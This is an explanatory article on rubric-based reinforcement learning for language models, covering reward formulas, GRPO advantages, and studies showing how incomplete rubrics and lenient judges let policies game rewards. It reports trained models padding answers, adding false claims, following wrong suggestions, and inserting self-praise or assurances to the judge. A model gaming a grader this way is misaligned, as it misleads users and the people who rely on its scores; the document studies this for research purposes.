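# Incomplete rubrics in reinforcement learning: failures that no criterion covers

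## How does a written rubric become a training reward?

A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging a piece of work, and developers now use rubrics to train large language models. During training, a model writes answers to a prompt, and a second model checks each answer against the rubric. The answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards to make high-scoring answers more likely. An incomplete rubric omits some fault that an answer can have, so that fault does not change the reward.

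The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one answer sampled from it. The judge is the model that checks each rollout, though some papers call it a "verifier" or "grader".

Rubrics came into training because many questions, unlike those in mathematics, often have no answer that a program can check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used fixed rules to reward a model, chiefly for matching the known final answer, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The model's accuracy on a 2024 US mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it stayed weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training tasks did not include. Rules of this kind cannot grade medical advice, where an accurate answer may still leave out an essential warning.

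Besides rubrics, developers had two ways to score open-ended answers. They could train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, though such models tend to respond to length and formatting, or they could ask a judge for a single grade from 1 to 10, which leaves the standard unstated. A rubric puts the standard in writing. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organized, separable and open to independent checking. This definition doesn't require completeness, so a rubric can have all four properties and still omit something important.

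### From seven criteria to one number

For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one medical and one scientific training set, each with about 20,000 prompts. The prompts have 7.5 criteria on average. One medical prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical quantity). The reference answer is only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm.

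The table paraphrases the rubric for this prompt. The last column shows the marks for an invented answer that gets the dose right and explains the caution, but omits the patient's blood values and does not interpret the base deficit, a measure of how acidic the blood is.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | Yes |
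| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | 4 | Yes |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, then notes the lower, safer dose | 3 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | No |
| Notes that the base deficit signals severe acidosis and calls for caution | 2 | No |
| Pitfall: omits the risks of rapid overcorrection when giving the full dose | −1 | No |

The judge supplies the yes-or-no marks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses typical judge instructions. The judge receives the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false mark for each criterion. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer satisfies every part. If a criterion describes a fault, the judge marks whether the fault is present, so a good answer gets a "false". The output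 has no place to record a fault that the rubric doesn't list.

Gunjal and colleagues turn the marks into a reward with a normalized weighted sum:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The invented answer earns 17 of the 22 points available from the six positive criteria, which gives a reward of 0.77.

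Negative weights need more care. If the −1 simply goes into the formula, the denominator shrinks to 21 and a flawless answer scores 22/21, which is more than 1. The literature has at least three ways around this:

- In their own training runs, Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and gave them positive weights. They also replaced the numbers in the table with fixed values by category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. The invented answer then scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81.
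- Mahmoud and colleagues keep the negative wording but give credit when the fault is absent, and divide by the sum of all weights with their signs removed. That makes 18 out of 23, or 0.78.
- HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, subtracts points for each fault present and divides by the positive points alone. The invented answer gets 17/22, and would drop to 16/22 if it fell into the pitfall.

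The three results are close here, but the penalty for a fault differs between conventions. Falling into the pitfall removes 17% of the available reward in the first scheme and about 4% in the second. The choice of convention also shifts the whole scale. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one untrained model on HealthBench and got 0.212 with the original method and 0.474 with their own, so rubric scores from different papers are hard to compare unless they use the same formula.

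Some training runs replace the sum with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gives for how well the answer satisfies the rubric as a whole. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and it did best in their experiments. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) on HealthBench than models trained on a grade the judge gave without a rubric. The single rating is harder to inspect because it doesn't show which criterion affected it. Gaps in a rubric are easiest to reason about with the explicit sum, so "rubric reward" below means that sum.

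### From one number to a change in the model

A reward of 0.78 might be good for a hard prompt or poor for an easy one, so it has to be compared with the score expected for that prompt. Most rubric training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. An older method, PPO, instead trains a separate model, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score.

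Each answer then receives an advantage, which states how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.6 and their population standard deviation is about 0.14. The best answer gets an advantage of +1.41, the two middle ones get 0, and the worst gets −1.41. The update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. It applies each answer's advantage to every token (word or fragment of a word) in that answer, including sentences that didn't affect the score.

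If all four answers instead score 0.6, every difference from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and by convention GRPO sets all the advantages to zero to avoid dividing by it. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the update then vanishes. If training includes a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model, only that penalty still acts. Four answers at 0.95 or four at 0.1 have the same effect, because GRPO uses only differences within the group. One answer may be sound and another may contain an invented statistic, but if the rubric gives them all equal scores, the policy learns nothing from the prompt about which is better. A rubric's ability to give different scores to different answers is usually called discrimination.

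Dividing by the standard deviation also means that small differences in score can produce the same advantages as large ones. If the four scores are 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, the advantages are again +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, describes this as a bias towards prompts whose answers vary little in score. With a rubric, a minor criterion can therefore affect the update as strongly as a major one once it is the only criterion on which the answers still differ.

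### Who writes the criteria

Experts write some rubrics by hand. HealthBench, the best-known example, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation (Zheng, Li and colleagues, *ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026), and a conversation can end up with a negative score. Most criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. HealthBench is meant for evaluation, though Gunjal and colleagues also used part of it for training.

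Physicians do not agree on how many criteria a rubric should have. In a pilot for their benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, Zheng and colleagues found that most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria for adequate coverage, and they settled on 30. That is nearly three times HealthBench's median and four times the average in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Hand-written rubrics are expensive, so most training sets rely on language models to write them. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model the question and a reference answer, and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each understandable without outside knowledge. To see how much the author matters, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different rubrics for HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 held-out conversations:

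| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

A model given a good reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own. Without that answer, its rubrics were less useful and barely better than comparing responses directly with the reference. However, HealthBench is also a set of rubrics, so a fault that its physicians also left out would not lower any of these scores.

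Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *The Rules of the Game*, that when a model writes the whole list of criteria in one pass, coverage depends on what it happens to produce in that call, and no step in the procedure checks for omissions. Rubrics that stay fixed from the start of training are called static. Adaptive rubrics, which change during training in response to the policy's answers, are one way to address the problem.

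### What the criteria look for

Presence-based criteria reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a clear layout. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example "Lists at least three symptoms of X." Absence-based criteria check for errors or things an answer should not include, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

Even in HealthBench, most criteria are presence-based. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, and counted 28,962 criteria that describe content to include and 12,218 that describe content to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted HealthBench's criteria by what each one checks and found that 76.1% of the weight is on presence and 22.5% on absence.

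A negative weight can penalize either an omission or something the response should not contain, so the sign of a weight does not reliably show the kind of criterion. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric has a negative weight but penalizes an omission, and the policy can avoid the penalty by adding a sentence about the risks. The instructions to the rubric-writing model required every medical pitfall to begin with "Does not mention", which describes an omission, or "Recommends", which describes something that should not be in the response.

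Pitfalls of this sort may not help much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed them from the rubrics and trained again, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write because whoever writes them has to predict how the model will go wrong.

### Judge error and uncovered failure

Reward hacking means raising the training reward while moving away from what that reward was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen with a rubric, and have measured both.

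The first way is judge error, where the judge marks an existing criterion wrongly. The fourth criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires both the multiplication and a lower dose as a precaution. If an answer showed 780 mEq without the lower dose, a careless judge would see the right number and mark the criterion as met. Accepting one half of a two-part requirement accounted for about a third of the wrongly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues classified.

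The second way is an uncovered failure, a fault that no criterion mentions. For example, an answer could meet all six positive criteria, avoid the pitfall, and cite a nonexistent clinical guideline to support its dose. Because no criterion covers invented sources, the answer receives the full reward even when the judge marks all seven items correctly.

Replacing the judge with a perfect one would distinguish the two cases. The first answer would lose its undeserved points, but the second would keep its full score because the perfect judge would still be answering the same seven questions.

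The same sentence can count as a judge error or an uncovered failure, depending on the rubric. If the rubric had included "contains no medically incorrect statements" and the judge had missed the invented guideline, the fault would be a judge error, and a stronger judge might catch it. Researchers can find judge errors by having better judges re-mark the same criteria, but to find an uncovered failure, someone has to look at the answer without the rubric. One way is rubric-free evaluation, in which a judge rates only the answer's overall quality.

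## What does training do with behaviour that no criterion mentions?

Training can change behaviour that no criterion mentions. A fault usually becomes more common if it tends to appear in answers that score well for other reasons, and rarer if it tends to appear in answers that score badly.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, make the gap explicit by splitting an answer's true quality into two parts:

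$$U(x, y) = w_E \cdot f_E(x, y) + w_I \cdot f_I(x, y)$$

Here $f_E$ holds the yes-or-no marks for the criteria in the rubric (E for explicit), and $f_I$ holds the marks for criteria that belong in a perfect rubric but are missing from this one (I for implicit). The weights $w_E$ and $w_I$ are negative for faults. The rubric reward $R$ includes only $w_E \cdot f_E$, so even with a perfect judge it differs from the true quality by $w_I \cdot f_I$.

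### One false claim in four answers

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, and two of them contain a false claim that no criterion covers. The claim should lower an answer's reward by 0.4.

| Answer | Rubric score | False claim? | True score | Rubric advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | −1.39 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.8 | No | 0.8 | +0.28 | +1.39 |
| C | 1.0 | Yes | 0.6 | +1.39 | +0.28 |
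| D | 0.7 | Yes | 0.3 | −0.28 | −1.39 |

The mean is 0.75 for the rubric scores and 0.55 for the true scores, and the standard deviation is about 0.18 for both. Answer B is the best of the four, but the update reinforces C most. It also discourages A most, although D is worse.

Together, the two answers with the false claim get +1.11 when they should get −1.11. The sum is only a rough guide to what happens to the claim, because the real update also depends on how the network's parameters link one answer to another. But its positive sign shows that the pressure favours the false claim.

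The sum is positive because answers with the claim average 0.85 on the rubric and those without it average 0.65. Adding a criterion against false claims would help only if its penalty were large enough. A penalty of 0.2 would cancel the advantage, and with a smaller one training would still favour the claim.

### The same claim in different answers

Now keep the four rubric scores and move the false claim to other answers:

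| Answers with the claim | Their mean score | Mean of the others | Their summed advantage | Pressure on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.85 | 0.65 | +1.11 | Reinforced |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | None |
| A and D | 0.60 | 0.90 | −1.66 | Suppressed |

The claim is equally bad in all three rows. What differs is its relation to the listed criteria.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that when optimization is weak, a fault that an answer either has or lacks becomes more common on a prompt exactly when answers with the fault have a higher mean reward than answers without it. The paper is about sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem covers any behaviour and any fixed reward. The size of the change also scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that already have the fault, so the frequency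 of a fault found in almost none or almost all of the answers barely changes.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula for the change after any update. Let $s(x, y)$ be 1 if an answer contains the fault and 0 if not, and let $\omega(x, y)$ be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The old share of faulty answers is $\mathbb{E}[s]$ and the new share is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, with both averages taken over the old policy's answers. Since $\mathbb{E}[\omega] = 1$, the difference is a covariance:

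$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to track how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The average rises if the trait occurs more often in the answers that training makes more likely, even if the trait doesn't cause those answers to succeed. Computing $\omega$ requires the updated policy, so the equation can account for a change only after it has happened.

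Soubki and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Reward depended only on a hidden quality score. They gave some answers a trait that correlated with quality but had no effect on reward, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. A trait that no answer had at the start could not appear.

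### A fault that accompanies good answers

The same team also ran an experiment with a real language model of half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Between runs, the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%. They then tested each trained model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions.

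Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included none, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the model by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it doesn't raise the reward. In every condition, the Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change.

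This experiment used an answer key, but GRPO treats a rubric score the same way. Faults can also easily accompany high rubric scores. Most criteria check whether an answer contains something, so an answer that makes more statements can meet more of them, but each extra statement may be wrong or irrelevant. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a strong judge, rubric scores rose while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness fell.

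### A fault unrelated to the score

If a fault is unrelated to the score, the expected effect of training on its frequency is zero, but individual groups can still make it more or less common. There are six ways to place a false claim in two of the four answers above, and only two of them give those answers a summed advantage of zero. The other four give −1.66, −1.11, +1.11 and +1.66. These sums average to zero over many groups, but a training run samples a limited number, so they may not cancel within one run.

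In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a language model while it trained on school mathematics. Five of them had almost no correlation with reward at the start, and these stayed close to their initial levels overall, though some moved temporarily. The run lasted only 20 updates, so it is weak evidence about drift over longer training.

A reward with no information can also change a policy systematically. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards by coin flip, so the expected advantage of every answer was zero. The policy still became more deterministic. They attribute this to clipping, a standard part of GRPO that limits how far an update can usefully change a token's probability. A fault present in half of a model's answers before training could then end up in nearly all of them or nearly none, even though the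 reward favours neither outcome.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers tended to find, among the many policies that solve a new task, one close to the starting model, and it preserved earlier abilities better. This should limit drift that brings no reward, but it gives less protection against a fault that helps raise the score.

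Strong optimization can also make a fault more or less common even when answers with and without it have the same mean reward. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealized policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. This policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger $\beta$ means stronger optimization and gives the highest rewards more influence.

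Suppose answers A to D are equally likely at first, and A and C contain the false claim. A and C average 0.75, as do B and D, but C has the top score. With $\beta = 1$, the share of answers containing the claim rises only from 50% to 50.7%. With $\beta = 10$, it rises to 84%. For the same reason, a fault that lowers the average score can become rarer under weak optimization but more common under strong optimization, if a few answers containing it score extremely well.

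### A fault that lowers the score by luck

Sometimes the listed criteria suppress an unlisted fault. For example, a rambling medical answer might run out of space before it gives the dose, and lose the points for it. The policy would then learn to ramble less, although no criterion mentions rambling.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains when a wrong reward does little harm. It analyses a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers to one prompt. An answer whose reward is below the policy's initial average will generally not gain probability, even if that reward is too high. In the first table, D's rubric score of 0.7 is more than double its true score, but it is still below the group's average, so D gets a negative advantage. C's inflated score is harmful because it puts C at the top of the group.

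Some reward errors help training. If a model is more likely to give a mediocre answer than the best one, training can make the mediocre answer still more likely and delay learning for a long time. Shang and colleagues prove that scoring the mediocre answer too low can speed up progress in this case. The size of a rubric's error alone therefore doesn't determine how much harm it does.

But this protection depends on a correlation that training can remove. If the policy learns to ramble and still give the dose, rambling answers score as well as concise ones, and training no longer discourages rambling. If the extra length also helps the policy meet other criteria, training encourages it.

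Rare faults have similar temporary protection. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards for improbable answers have a negligible effect over a given length of training. But the highest starting probability their proof allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so for a long run it covers only faults that start out extremely rare.

### Virtues that earn nothing

A rubric can also omit a criterion that would reward something good. Suppose none of the four answers contains a false claim, but only A mentions a dangerous drug interaction, which should add 0.4 to its score. A's true score is then 0.9, which is above the group's average and should give it an advantage of +0.45. The rubric gives A a score of 0.5 and an advantage of −1.39, so training makes the answer with the useful warning less likely.

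Rezaei and colleagues illustrate both kinds of omission with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. The rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers describe this test correctly:

- One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the paper treats as a useful detail.
- The other adds that the calcium carbonate formed in the test is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which the paper treats as accurate but unnecessary.

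Both answers get the full score. If the other two answers in a group of four omit limewater, the two full-score answers get +1 each and the others get −1. The update then reinforces both additions equally, along with the rest of each answer.

The supposedly useful detail is also wrong, because sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too (Vedantu, *Is there any other gas than CO2 that turns limewater milky?*). The first answer therefore contains an error that no criterion covers, and adding a criterion to reward its extra sentence would make the rubric worse.

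### How wrong can one update be?

Rezaei and colleagues use the split between listed and unlisted criteria to motivate OnlineRubrics, their method for adding criteria during training. Their Proposition 1 limits how far the rubric's gradient can be from the true one. A gradient is the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters. For each answer, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the direction that makes this answer more likely, and the policy gradient averages these directions, weighted by reward:

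$$g_U = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\, U(x,y)], \qquad g_R = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\, R(x,y)]$$

The listed criteria cancel when one is subtracted from the other. With $Y = w_I \cdot f_I$ for the missing part of the reward, the error is

$$g_U - g_R = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\, Y]$$

The bound follows in four steps:

1. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. Subtracting the mean of $Y$ therefore changes nothing, and only differences in $Y$ between answers matter.
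2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the error is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}$ times $\sqrt{\text{Var}(Y)}$.
3. The variance of $Y$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$.
4. Each mark is 0 or 1, so $Y$ can never be larger in size than the sum of the missing weights with their signs removed, written $\|w_I\|_1$.

Together these give

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\|^2}\; \|w_I\|_1$$

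The printed proof has equals signs at steps 3 and 4, where it needs "less than or equal to". Step 3 is an equality only if $Y$ averages zero. Step 4 is an equality only if every answer meets every missing criterion and all the weights have the same sign. Both can be equalities only when the missing criteria carry no weight. The result still holds with the inequalities, and the bound could be halved, because $Y$ stays within a range of width $\|w_I\|_1$ and its standard deviation is therefore at most half that width.

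### What the bound leaves out

The bound measures the size of the error but not its direction. Changing which of answers A to D contains the false claim leaves the missing weight at 0.4, but it can change whether training makes the claim more or less likely. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods (2019)* describes a related effect for policy gradients in general, where an error can speed up or slow down learning depending on whether it points along the true gradient or against it.

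Reducing the bound can also increase the actual error. Suppose longer answers always include both a useful caveat worth +0.4 and padding worth −0.4, and shorter answers include neither. If the rubric omits both criteria, the two omissions cancel and the gradient is correct. Adding a criterion for only the caveat reduces the missing weight from 0.8 to 0.4, but makes the rubric wrongly favour longer answers.

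The proposition also assumes that true quality is a weighted sum over a finite list of criteria, and such a list may not exist. Nobody can calculate $\|w_I\|_1$ without knowing which criteria are missing. The judge must also mark the listed criteria correctly, since any mistakes would add a second error to the gradient. Rezaei and colleagues describe their method as a step towards a tighter bound and do not claim that it recovers the full list.

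The proposition also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can turn a small omission into a large error. Take the earlier group with scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, and suppose the first answer has an unlisted fault that should lower its score by 0.02. Its rubric advantage is +1.41, but its true advantage is −1, an error of 2.41. The error for answer C in the first example was only 1.11, although the missing weight there was 0.4, twenty times as large.

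Finally, the bound covers only one update. It compares two gradients for the same policy, but after the first step, a policy trained on the rubric differs from one trained on true quality. Small errors in a consistent direction can then add up.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, study this problem for gradient methods in general. If the error in the gradient is always smaller than the true gradient, training can still reach a point where the true gradient is zero. If the error has a fixed part that does not shrink with the true gradient, they can guarantee only that the true gradient becomes roughly as small as the error. The fixed part matters late in training, when the true gradient is small and even a modest error can outweigh it.

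One of their examples shows that a bounded error in the gradient can move a solution arbitrarily far from the correct one. The task is to minimize a function whose lowest point is at zero and whose slope is 1 everywhere to the right of 1. In that region, the true gradient would move the solution left, towards zero. If every gradient is too low by 2, the measured slope there is −1, and each step moves the solution further right, without limit.

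## Which failures have rubrics missed, and how were they detected?

The best-documented failures that rubrics have missed are padding, digression and false statements, which all increased in one medical training run while the rubric score rose. Mahmoud and colleagues found them by having the same judges compare answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. Other teams have caught policies adding self-praise to their answers, or assurances to the judge that every instruction had been followed. These cases began mostly as judge errors, but some of the resulting clutter was also a failure that no criterion covered.

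### Four training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on medical and science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of criteria that language models generate from reference answers. The 500 prompts the team analysed have 12,956 criteria, or about 26 each. The four main runs all used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and differed only in the field and the judge.

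The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The team compared both with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of marks in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and when it disagreed it was usually too generous. In science, it gave credit that the panel refused on almost one mark in five.

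The panel consists of models too, so the team checked it against about 3,200 marks from experts in medicine and a similar number in science. The panel members and the strong judge agreed with the experts about equally well, all scoring between 79 and 82 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that counts passes and fails equally. The weak judge scored lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

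### Errors that a better judge removes

To track judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since an earlier checkpoint. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this rate rose from about 39% to 65% under the weak judge, so most of the new credit was undeserved by the end, but it showed no upward trend under the strong judge.

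A larger policy did not solve the problem. When the team repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again rose by about 25 points, although the panel gave the larger policies higher scores.

HealthBench scores on 1,000 conversations followed the same pattern. Under the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The strong-judge medical run appeared successful by both measures.

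### The same judges with and without the rubric

For that run, the team had the panel compare the trained model's answers with those of the base model (the model before training). The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

In the rubric-free comparison, each judge received only the question and the two answers. It rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities, then gave each an overall rating with no prescribed weighting of those qualities. The team presented each pair in both orders and averaged the ratings to cancel any preference for the answer that came first.

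| Rubric-free rating (1–7) | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

According to each of the three judges, the trained model improved only on completeness and got worse on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

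The two kinds of judgement also disagreed in a consistent direction. Both produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the trained model won under the rubric and the base model won with the rubric-free judges. The reverse happened 8 times. Random mistakes by the judges would have produced a more even split.

This comparison comes close to the perfect-judge test for telling rubric gaps from judge errors. If the training judge's mistakes had caused the whole problem, better judges applying the same rubric should have rated the trained model worse. Instead, they preferred it by a wide margin. But the panel's judges are imperfect and may share some of the training judge's mistakes.

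Training with a stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points in the weak-judge run and 0.95 in the strong-judge run, apparently based on GPT-5.4's ratings alone. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the strong-judge science run, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

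### What the medical rubrics left out

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort the criteria by what each one checks. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria for 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
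| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Half of the rubric weight is for stating specific facts, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Such a criterion rewards a true statement even if the statements around it are false. Scores for safety disclaimers rose the most, but the judges' safety rating fell slightly. A stock sentence about seeing a doctor can earn the points without making the rest of the advice safer.

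The rubric covered some of the faults but gave them little weight. The share of presence-based weight that answers met rose by 14.9 percentage points, which added about 13.4 points to a score out of 100. The share of absence-based weight they met fell by 2.0 percentage points, which subtracted less than 0.2 points. A policy that included more facts but broke a few prohibitions would therefore score much higher.

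A criterion such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements" is either met or not, so the first false statement loses all the points and later ones lose none. Before training, answers already failed nearly two-thirds of such criteria, weighted by points. Where they failed, the rubric in effect did not cover further errors.

A rubric can omit conciseness because the instructions for writing it don't require it. Gunjal and colleagues told their rubric-writing model to add a criterion about conciseness "if brevity is valued", and to make it optional. Under their fixed weights, a policy that lengthens its answer to meet one more essential criterion would gain more than three times what it could lose on conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues used different rubrics, so these instructions and weights don't explain their result.

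### More claims and more false ones

During the medical run with the strong judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints and checked them. Both the number of claims and the number of incorrect claims rose.

To relate these numbers to the rubric, they had to allow for the difficulty of the prompts. Hard prompts produce low rubric scores and many errors, so pooling all the answers makes high scores seem to go with accuracy. They therefore subtracted each prompt's own average from its value at every checkpoint:

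$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is a quantity such as answer length for prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its mean over all checkpoints. Subtracting the mean leaves the change within each prompt. The table gives the correlations between these changes.

| | Length | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based criteria met | +0.53 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
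| Absence-based criteria met | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false showed no relation to these criteria. The simplest reading is that the policy made more claims at a similar error rate.

The correlations are weak evidence of a cause. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences between prompts but not trends that all prompts share, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Absence-based scores hardly changed over the run, so they would show little correlation with length in any case. Mahmoud and colleagues call the analysis correlational and suggest testing the explanation by retraining with a rebalanced rubric or with added criteria against particular faults.

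### Measures that missed the decline

Rubric scores and HealthBench both rose in the run that the rubric-free judges marked down.

| Strong-judge medical run | Base model | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rubric weight met, according to the panel | 29.2% | 42.7% |
| HealthBench score | 0.214 | 0.316 |
| Overall quality without a rubric (1–7) | 4.91 | 3.89 |

HealthBench has different authors and criteria, but it also gives most of its weight to content that should be present. When the team repeated the rubric-free comparison on HealthBench's own prompts, completeness rose by 0.84, while factual correctness fell by 0.42, conciseness by 1.38 and overall quality by 0.24. A higher HealthBench score did not mean that the judges liked the answers better, even on these prompts.

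The decline was much smaller than on the RubricHub prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker pattern to HealthBench's better balance between presence and absence. That balance can't explain the rubric-free ratings, because the judges were not given HealthBench's criteria and the policy was not trained on those criteria. The prompts may explain the smaller decline, since answers to them grew by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.8 on the RubricHub prompts.

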